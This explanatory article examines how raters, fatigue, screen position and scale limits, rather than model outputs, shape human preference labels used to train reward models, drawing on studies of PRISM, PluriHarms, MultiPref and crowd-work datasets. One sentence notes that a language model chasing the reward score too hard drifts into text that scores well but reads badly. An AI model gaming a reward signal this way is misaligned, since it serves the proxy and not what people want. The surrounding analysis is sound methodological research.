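# How raters and labelling conditions, rather than model outputs, change human feedback

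## What does a rater's label record besides the quality of the output?

In language model development, human feedback means people's judgments of what a model writes. Developers use these judgments to train and compare models. The people who make the judgments are raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers. Raters for the best-known models are mostly professionals who work through data vendors, though chat products also ask ordinary users which of two answers they like better. A rater's judgment depends on the answers, but also on the rater's tastes, the time of day, the screen layout and the wording of the question. A rater effect is any change in a judgment that comes from the rater or the labelling conditions while the output stays the same.

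### How a choice between two answers trains a model

The most common form of feedback is a comparison. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. The rater only has to prefer the winning response to the other one, so it need not be good or even correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reports that raters often use a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" (the eight-point version has no middle, so it rules out ties). Developers then commonly drop the degrees and keep only which side won. Lambert also reports that the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a small contract.

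From these labels developers build a reward model, which gives any response a score. They take a language model and add a small layer that puts out a single number for a prompt and response together. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

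where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the quantity −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) as small as possible on average over the labels. When the chosen response already leads by one point, that quantity is 0.31. When it trails by one point, the quantity is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores the other way.

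The language model's own training comes last. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases it too hard drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

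maximise: average score − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Lambert derives the best solution, in which the new probability of a response is its old probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, an extra 0.3 points of score multiplies the odds of a response by e^3, or about 20. The increase is the same whether the 0.3 points came from better writing or from something about the raters.

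### Four parts of one label

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a particular picture of choice, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out. Each response has some true worth to the rater. The rater perceives that worth with a random error and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors follow one standard bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula comes out exactly. This picture has room for the responses and for chance, and for nothing else. A fuller description of one label needs two more terms:

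lean toward A = (r_A − r_B) + s + o + e

The rater chooses A when the sum is above zero. The term s is the stable rater effect, a lasting difference between this rater and others. The term o is the occasion effect, a change in the same rater's judgment from one moment or setting to another, and e is random noise.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published decomposition to this sum, adapted from survey research and psychological testing. It splits the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator, and a situational term for factors such as fatigue, distraction and hunger. The situational term also includes pure chance, which the sum above keeps separate because tiredness, unlike chance, can push choices in a particular direction. In a comparison, much of what the paper calls difficulty appears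 as a small gap between r_A and r_B. Chew and colleagues found evidence for their components in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, so the decomposition has support from annotation in general but not yet from preference labels.

One prompt in the preference dataset MultiPref asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One response is 356 words long and includes a numbered list of factors to consider. The other is 53 words long and says the choice comes down to personal taste. The first part of the label is the difference between these responses, with both texts held fixed. If a typical rater considers the short response 0.4 points better, they pick it 60% of the time when nothing else influences them (these numbers are invented).

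A rater who has always liked thorough answers shows a stable rater effect. For this rater, the long response in the same pair gains a full point, and the chance of picking the short one falls to 35%, today and next month alike. The typical rater shows an occasion effect late in a shift, when they skim and favor the response on the left by 0.6 points. They then pick the short response 73% of the time when it is on the left and 45% of the time when it is on the right. The remaining variation is random noise. Even when the typical rater is fresh, sees the same layout every time and has no memory of earlier answers, the short response wins only 60 times in 100, and no fact about the rater or the screen predicts which 60.

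In real data, these parts are mixed together. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, where one person had scored the identical exchange more than once. One rater scored an exchange of "Hello" and the model's polite greeting three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Because the rater and the output were the same each time, neither the output's quality nor the rater's stable tendencies can explain the differences. Three scores are too few to tell whether the differences came from the occasion or from chance. Separating the two requires many repeated ratings with the conditions recorded, which few datasets have.

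### Random noise and systematic shift

Random noise has no consistent direction, so it averages out as labels accumulate. In the necklace example, 100 labels from typical raters would usually put the short response's share within about five points of 60%, and 10,000 labels within half a point. Averaging doesn't remove a systematic shift, which always pushes the share the same way. If every skimming rater sees the short response on the left, more labels bring the share closer to 73% instead of 60%.

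The same cause can produce either a shift or something like noise. If half the raters see the short response on the left and the other half see it on the right, the share comes to 59%, close to the truth. Raters favour the left as strongly as before, but the effect is now more like noise than a shift. Stable effects behave similarly. A taste for length cancels out when as many raters have the opposite taste, but persists when the pool leans one way.

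Standard training methods allow for noise much more readily than for shifts. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two common refinements of the Bradley-Terry model. One multiplies the score difference by a "rationality coefficient" that is high for careful raters and near zero for those who answer at random. The other, from an influential 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Both move the predicted probability of a choice toward 50% but never past it. For two identical responses, both predict an even split, but the skimming rater above picks the left one 65% of the time.

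There is some evidence that less consistent raters tend to give lower harm scores. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Symmetric noise around a common value is unlikely to explain these results. They don't show that inconsistency causes leniency, however, because raters who score most prompts near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which could explain part of the link. They are also only indirect evidence about choices between two responses, because the raters scored prompts.

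### When is a difference between raters an error?

A stable rater effect can come from a bad habit or a conviction. A rater who prefers a 356-word answer about necklaces may have slipped into treating length as a sign of effort, or may simply value a full answer, and the label looks the same in both cases. For a long time, the field took a majority vote and treated minority labels as noise, whatever the reason for them. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue instead that variation between people is worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They count a label as an error if it results from sloppiness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface, and as legitimate if it results from ambiguity in the task or a difference in outlook.

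*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for their view from preference labels. The researchers recovered the individual labels behind MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and found that raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of those pairs and sorted the likely causes. Verbosity was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed or weighed differently, were a likely cause in 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste.

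This is good evidence that the pairs gave people something to disagree about. It is weaker evidence about why any one rater chose as they did, because the researchers sorted the pairs without questioning the raters. Someone who picks the short answer because they are exhausted gives the same label as someone who prefers brevity. The sorting also required judgment, and the three researchers who checked it agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

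Researchers who defend disagreement between raters mostly accept that some labels are still bad. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement on subjective tasks as signal to capture, but also recommends strict procedures to reduce noise. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to discard noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the right answers better than older methods. Labelling conditions could still distort the results of such a model. If most members of one group worked at night, the model would treat an effect of the night shift as a difference in the group's views.

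*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label and what the rater really thinks. This definition works well for misclicks, but it is less useful when raters interpret a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both report honest judgments and would repeat them next week, but they have answered different questions. Whether their disagreement is a conflict of values or a flaw in the questionnaire depends on the purpose of the question.

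*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the way to treat disagreement between raters depends on the purpose of the labels. A descriptive project surveys what people believe, so varied labels are welcome, while a prescriptive project needs every rater to apply one written standard. In the paper's experiment, three groups of 20 raters labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Raters who were asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed weakly (kappa 0.20). Agreement was much higher in a group given detailed guidelines (0.78), but not in a group given the guideline-style question and a short definition without the guidelines (0.15). The first group's disagreement is useful information in a survey of opinion, but it is a defect if the labels are meant to enforce a content policy.

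### Three jobs a label can do

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, applies this idea to preference labels and distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters stand in for the designers and judge as the designers would if they had the time. OpenAI wrote of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences", and it used agreement with its own researchers to select raters. In the second role, evidence, raters help establish something the designers don't know, such as a fact or the standards of a community. Coyne places Anthropic's early work here because its crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In the third role, authority, raters settle how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects, much as a jury or a small legislature would. Coyne says this role requires the pool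 of raters to be a random or representative sample and the developer to consent to its having a say.

Another MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none and the other lists some. Suppose 70% of raters in one country and 40% in another prefer the refusal. On the extension view, the designers have a policy, and the pool whose labels depart further from it is the worse one. Coyne calls worries about whether the pool is representative "misplaced" on this view. If the labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether hitting a dog harms it, the two majorities cannot both be right, and the sensible response is to find raters who know more about dogs. If the labels are evidence about community standards, both figures may be accurate. On the authority view, the purpose of collecting the labels may have been to find this gap, and screening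 out raters who disagree with the designers would take the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

The labels alone are not enough to classify a difference between pools of raters. Real projects make this harder by leaving the rater's role unstated. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a rater could read this as a request for company policy, personal opinion or public opinion. Raters on the same project may therefore be answering different questions. Coyne suggests that this explains part of the low agreement between raters, which is plausible, but the paper is philosophical and does not test it.

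### Are tiredness and screen position unwanted in every role?

Occasion effects, such as the effect of where a response appears on the screen, seem like an easier case. A designer who prefers the refusal still prefers it when it moves to the right of the screen, so a label that changes with position does not represent the designer's preference. It is also poor evidence of which response is better. The usual reason for trusting many raters is Condorcet's jury theorem: if each rater is right more often than not and they err independently, a large majority is almost certainly right. If raters share a tendency to choose the response on the left, their errors are not independent, and extra raters add little.

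Authority is the harder test, because a judgment given with authority counts whatever the reasons behind it. A tired legislator's vote, for example, still counts. But if swapping the positions of the two responses reverses the result, whoever laid out the screen has decided the matter instead of the population. That is usually the developer, so a position effect quietly returns to the designers the power they had agreed to share. Long shifts similarly give some of that power to whoever sets the work schedule.

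A deeper objection comes from psychologists, who have long argued that people often form a preference when asked, out of whatever comes to mind. When they do, there is no earlier preference for the labelling conditions to distort. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. One PRISM rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Both readings are fair, and the variation is evidence of what the rater cares about. But they treat variation that follows presentation order or surface wording as something "the model should not learn". The distinction seems right, because whether a reply is evasive depends on the reply itself and not on which side of the screen it appears.

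The claim holds for screen position in all three roles. It is harder to assess for tiredness, partly because raters gain practice as they tire. Kaufmann and colleagues list growing familiarity with the task among the things that change answers over a session, so a late label that differs from an early one may be the better one. Users also get tired. If a developer wants to know what people prefer to read at the end of a working day, a tired rater's preference for 53 words over 356 is relevant evidence. But a tired rater on the two-hundredth comparison is a poor substitute for a tired user who wants to buy a necklace, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether preferences from a professional labelling job carry over to users at all. A developer who wants tired judgments would do better to recruit tired users than to rely on whatever fatigue the vendor's schedule produces.

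## How much do labels vary when the output stays the same?

The simplest way to measure how much of a label comes from the rater is to show one person the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that this rarely happens in preference data, so the only direct evidence is one small repeat test on preference labels and some accidental repeats in a public dataset. Panels in which several people scored the same outputs add indirect evidence.

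### The same comparison three days later

In the main study of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Raters used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again, with the text unchanged and their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had said "slightly better".

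A short calculation connects these figures with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a rater picks their favoured response with probability p each time, and the two choices are independent. The rater then repeats the choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.8. On an average pair, these raters behaved as if they favoured one response four to one, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4 points. The same calculation gives 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. These estimates are rough because the calculation ignores ties in the second session and treats all pairs as equally hard. It also can't separate random noise from occasion effects.

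With 75 comparisons, sampling error alone puts the true rate anywhere from about 57% to 77%, and the range should be wider still because only ten people supplied the data. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could easily arise by chance in samples this small. The 68% figure may also be higher than is typical. A language model had picked out the pairs with the largest differences, so raters may choose less consistently between ordinary pairs. Some raters may also have remembered what they chose three days earlier, which would push the figure up.

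The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences. It predicted the rater's choice 72.8% of the time, close to the 74% rate at which raters with strong preferences agreed with themselves. If the 85% estimate is right, even a model that always predicted the output a rater tends to prefer would match only about 85% of single labels.

Measuring raters' consistency in an ordinary labelling project would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 job. They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeated items are enough to judge one rater's consistency, which seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, a rater who gives the same label 68% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88%, and someone clicking at random would average 50%. A hundred repeats per rater would narrow the margin to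 about nine points either way.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in PRISM in which the same rater had scored nearly the same item twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the usual shift in a rater's scores.

The search behind the 20% figure matched prompts but let the responses vary, so the figure doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves about a fixed output. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. The researchers sorted these 44 pairs by likely cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning scores with no real opinion behind them, and 14 as preferences the rater formed on the spot. Four looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like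 a real but unsettled view.

The 57% is the share of non-attitudes, or ratings with no opinion behind them, among 44 cases in which a rater gave different scores to an identical exchange. The sample excludes cases where the score stayed the same, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common each type is among all ratings. The sorting also depended heavily on the subject of the exchange. The researchers reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting, so they classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The 57% therefore partly reflects how often people repeat small talk.

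It's also unclear how much time passed between the two scores. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people chatted with models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After the opening message, each new message got two replies from the same model, and two short replies can easily be identical. In some of the 44 cases, the rater may therefore have scored both copies on one screen, seconds apart. One rater told a model that "Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person" and scored the same agreeing reply 63 and 85. People rarely type a sentence like that twice, so both copies probably appeared on one screen.

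Two scores given on the same screen can't reveal the effects of tiredness or mood. The rater may instead have looked for a difference because the task seemed to require one. The slider showed no numbers, so small mismatches are to be expected, though not mismatches of 50 points. Where the repeats came at different points in a conversation, the context had changed. For example, "How can I help you today?" is a good reply to a first greeting but a poor one after five minutes of discussion.

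The same paper also reports a much higher figure, which calls for even more caution. In a robustness check, 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs with similar prompts had scores that differed by 15 points or more, and 26,582 of the pairs tested had exactly the same prompt. But PRISM contains only 27,172 user messages, of which 26,673 are distinct, so repeated messages could not have produced that many identical-prompt pairs. Nearly all of those pairs must be different replies to one message. Kirk and colleagues collected the scores to find out which reply people preferred, so a gap between them is not a sign of inconsistency.

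### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 raters through the website Prolific and had each score the same 150 prompts for harm. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. Of the 673 resulting pairs of scores, 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points.

Many of those gaps are reasonable, because in four of the seven pairs one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. More than half of the 240 gaps came from these four pairs. One researcher judged that the prompts in each of the other three pairs mean the same thing, but their two scores still differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

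The three equivalent pairs behaved quite differently from one another:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

For the app prompts, individual raters changed their scores a lot, but the changes cancelled out, as random noise would. For the reactor prompts, the average moved by 15 points, which is a systematic shift. The wording may have caused it, or raters may have seen a real difference, since only one of the two prompts mentions "ignoring alarms". Scores for the Goldman Sachs prompts look the most consistent, but nearly everyone found both questions harmless, and scores close to zero can't differ much. The consistency therefore doesn't show that raters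 took more care over these prompts.

### Can the scale make strict raters look consistent?

Scores also have little room to vary at the top of the scale, which may partly explain why less consistent raters gave lower harm scores. For this comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency within themes such as self-harm and privacy, rather than with repeat items. They divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that rater's scores. A low ratio counts as consistent. But a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who carefully tells them apart can get a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same high score.

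The limit of 100 points has a similar effect. In an invented example, two raters perceive four self-harm prompts in exactly the same way. One scores them 60, 75, 90 and 100. The other is 30 points stricter but can't go above 100, so gives 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is about 230 for the first rater and about 19 for the second, although both judge equally carefully.

Dividing by the rater's overall variance corrects only part of this. Suppose the lenient rater scores four mild prompts 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the strict one scores them 30, 40, 50 and 60. Over all eight prompts, the strict rater's variance is only 40% lower than the lenient rater's, because the ceiling doesn't affect the mild scores. The self-harm ratio is therefore 0.18 for the lenient rater and 0.02 for the strict one. In PluriHarms the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65, and some of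 that could come from the ceiling. Measuring how much would require an analysis that allows for the limits of the scale, or one restricted to prompts that even strict raters score near the middle.

The published estimate that leaving out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts also looks too high. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the full pool, draws from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% matches the two counts added together (28 of 150), but only the first count measures the effect of leaving out inconsistent raters, so 11% is probably the better figure.

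Even 11% is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would flip between two halves of the pool chosen at random. Panels of five will often reach different verdicts on a prompt whose average rating is close to 50. Li and colleagues deliberately weighted the dataset toward such prompts, taking about 64% from the middle three of eleven intended harm levels. The same difference between raters would change fewer verdicts on more clear-cut prompts.

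### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Raters can also lose track of their own answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a psychology method called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected. The pages had no A or B labels and did not show the other response.

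Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters objected to none. One rater chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% includes everyone who did not object, and some of them probably noticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater wrote that the response was not the one they had picked, so criticizing the text was not enough. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the trick afterwards. Some of the written reasons also fitted the rater's original choice better than the response they were shown.

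These results show that raters monitor their own choices weakly, but not that the first choice was wrong or even unstable. Raters made that choice before the swap, with both responses in view. Someone can pick the better response for good reasons and forget a moment later which one it was. Each person judged each pair only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would choose the same way again. Testing that requires showing raters the same pair again, as in the three-day test.

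The difficulty of the pairs also matters. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If two responses are about equally good, a person can honestly defend either and has little reason to remember which one they chose.

Wu argues that a rater who stays silent after a swap lets a corrupted label into the training data, but that is true only if something on the labelling platform has reversed the choice, which normally doesn't happen. The experiment is more useful as a warning about quality checks, because a fluent written reason is poor evidence that the platform recorded the rater's choice correctly. If a software fault did reverse labels, asking raters to confirm them would probably catch few of the errors. Wu separately studied how much damage reversed labels do by corrupting the training data of reward models.

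### When the rater matters more than the system

Repeat tests compare a rater with themselves. When several people judge the same outputs, researchers can also estimate how much of the variation comes from differences between people. They do this by splitting the total variance of the scores into variance components, one for each source of variation. For a test of several language models, a simple version is

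score = overall average + model + rater + item + (model × rater) + (item × rater) + remainder

The rater term captures strictness, because some people give higher scores to everything. The model × rater term captures taste, because one person may favour a model that another dislikes. Both are stable rater effects, but they distort the labels in different ways.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) used this method to check its own benchmark. Eight language models summed up the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated all eight models' emojis for the same 290 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 6,960 scores. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, while the best and worst models' averages were only 0.34 points apart. Differences in the raters' strictness accounted for 22.1% of the total variation, differences between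 sentences for 18.8%, and differences between models for 0.7%.

Rater strictness, which accounts for the 22.1%, did not change the ranking of the models, because every rater scored every model and a strict rater lowered all eight averages equally. Strictness doesn't affect a preference label either, since a rater who dislikes both responses still has to say which is better. The ranking did change when raters favoured different models. This model × rater term made up only about 2.3% of the variation, but that is more than three times the share due to the models themselves.

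Part of this variation came from length. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, another gave about a tenth, and the number of emoji made no clear difference to the third rater's scores. The models' ranking also depended on which raters were included. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third when all three raters' scores were combined, first when one rater was left out, and last when a different rater was left out.

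The usual statistical test does not detect this problem. It averages the three raters' scores and treats the 290 sentences as the sample, and it found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. That result is sound for these three raters, but extending it to raters in general requires the differences between models to be large relative to the raters' disagreements about the models. The mean squares were 11.85 for the models and 20.25 for the disagreements, a ratio of 0.59. If the models were all equally good, the ratio would be about 1 on average, so the data give no evidence of a real difference. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated raters as the sample, none of the 28 pairs differed significantly.

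### How many raters does a ranking need?

Researchers can use the same components to predict how reliable a larger study would be. The generalisability coefficient, G, is the share of the variation in the models' average scores that reflects real differences between models. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a common target:

G = V_m / (V_m + V_mr/R + V_mi/N + V_e/(R × N))

R is the number of raters and N the number of items. V_m is the variance between models, V_mr comes from raters' different tastes in models, V_mi comes from models doing better on some items than on others, and V_e is the remaining variance. Adding items shrinks the last two terms but not V_mr/R. The published values are about 0.012 for V_m and 0.068 for V_mr. With three raters, G is 0.34 for 290 sentences and would be only about 0.35 for an unlimited number. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a G of 0.8 would take 27 raters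 and 0.9 would take 70.

Even 27 is probably too optimistic. The published values of G can be reproduced only by treating the whole observed spread between the eight averages as real. The standard estimate first subtracts the spread that rater disagreement alone would produce, which here would leave nothing. If the models are equally good, no number of raters will produce a reliable ranking.

Three raters are too few to estimate reliably how much raters vary in general. With a panel this small, the usual 95% range for the variance in strictness runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. All three raters were university-educated and of similar age, and they judged emojis in one language on one benchmark. The models' 0.7% share also depends on the models being so similar. A test that included one very bad model would raise that share and need fewer raters. The formula doesn't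 depend on these details, so whenever raters differ in which model they favour, adding items can't make up for having too few raters.

A larger panel gives a better idea of how reliable one person's score is. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had 124 crowd workers rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, and kept the work of 117. The reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging about five ratings per conversation raised this to between 0.41 and 0.69. If r is the reliability of one rating, the average of k ratings has reliability

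k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take 10 raters per conversation for accuracy and 30 for humanness.

Differences in strictness distorted the scores in this study because each conversation had its own small group of raters. A conversation that happened to get strict raters looked worse than it was. When Müller and colleagues left strictness out of their analysis, the estimated reliability of a single rating fell to zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Agreement between raters reappeared once they estimated how strict each person was.

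Neither panel produced preference labels, and the film conversations were between two people, without a language model. The numbers of raters therefore don't transfer directly to comparisons between responses. Splitting a preference label in the same way would require several raters to each judge the same pairs more than once. Raters in the emoji panel judged the same items but didn't repeat their judgements, while the three-day test had repeated judgements but each person judged answers only to their own questions.

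## Do raters judge differently as they tire?

Fatigue could change a rater's labels in at least three ways. The rater may judge less accurately, repeat the same answer without much thought, or start to prefer a different kind of response. These changes produce different patterns in time-stamped labels, and most studies could detect only one or two of them.

When accuracy falls, a rater's choices depend less on the responses. For example, a rater might pick the better of two clearly unequal responses 90% of the time when fresh and 70% when tired. Preference labels have no answer key, so this decline would only show up as lower agreement with other raters, or with the rater's own earlier choices on repeat items.

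Repetition on a comparison screen might mean clicking the left-hand response again and again. Time-stamped labels would then contain longer runs of identical answers. But runs also occur by chance. If a rater's labels are independent of one another, and label k makes up a share p_k of them, the average run length is about

1 / (1 − Σ p_k²)

Runs of the same label average two choices for a rater who chooses left and right equally often, and 5.6 for one who chooses left 90% of the time. Runs therefore get longer whenever one label becomes more common, even if the rater is still paying attention.

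A rater whose taste has changed can be as careful and consistent as before. In the necklace example, the 53-word response might win 60% of the time in the morning and 75% in the evening, whichever side of the screen it is on. If everyone on the shift changes the same way, agreement between raters stays high and the usual quality checks miss the change. To detect it, a developer needs people to judge the same pairs, or at least comparable ones, early and late in the shift.

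### Studies that follow raters over time

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) looked at single sessions in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which crowd workers named the objects in small pictures. The main evidence for stable quality comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), which studied people doing image tasks on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

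| | Abdulmumin and colleagues | Mou and colleagues | Hata and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sentiment of about 3,500 tweets | Objects in 200 images per person | Describing images, writing questions about them, checking the answers |
| People | 3 | 2,571 | 657, 128 and 177 (one figure per task) |
| Period | About ten weeks | One session | Three to nine months |
| Early and late results | Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 to 0.60 | 18 people lost more than 10 points of accuracy | Average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6%, 88.4% to 87.5% and 88.1% to 89.0% |

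In the Setswana study, any two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first of seven batches and to about 70% in the last. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. The increase was clear for two students and weak for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as "autopilot" labelling.

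The increase in run length could reflect a change in where the students drew the line between negative and neutral, by far their most common disagreement, rather than autopilot. With the dataset's final mix of labels (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral), the formula above gives an average run of 1.6 for a student who pays full attention. If that student came to label 55% of tweets neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive, the average would rise to about 1.8 without any autopilot. Comparing each student's runs with those in a random shuffle of the same labels would help separate the two explanations.

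Labelling speed did not predict agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. The best predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. But the gaps were longest in the late batches, when exams were approaching, so the link with agreement may partly reflect other changes over the ten weeks. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but near-perfect agreement within a minute also raises the possibility that they sat together and talked.

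The CIFAR-10H data suit the question better because every image has a known answer and each worker labelled 200 in a row. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's first hundred images with the second hundred. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for only 18 of the 2,571 workers (0.7%). If every worker had stayed at 95%, chance would have produced about one drop that large. Less accurate workers vary more, so chance could explain a few others, but probably not all 18. Harder images don't explain the declines either, since other workers stayed accurate on the same images.

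These workers' accuracy fell in different ways. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered completely, which looks more like distraction than fatigue. Nine of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, so such checks can miss a large decline. We would also need to count the workers who improved by more than 10 points to know whether sessions made people worse overall.

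Experts may show larger changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The radiologists could have become less accurate, or they could have become more cautious and flagged more cases of every kind. Distinguishing these explanations also requires the share of cancers they found.

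### Why did the long-term workers stay so steady?

Hata and colleagues did not find the fatigue they expected. They looked only at workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took roughly five to seven hours. Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by only about three points on average between the start and end of their time on a task. On the question-writing task, a worker's average over the first five tasks predicted the average over the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 points.

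Their writing did become more repetitive. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions. A small minority, about 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions, settled on generic sentences that fit almost any picture. These answers were still correct, so a check on accuracy alone would have passed them. The same could happen when a project asks raters to explain their preferences in writing.

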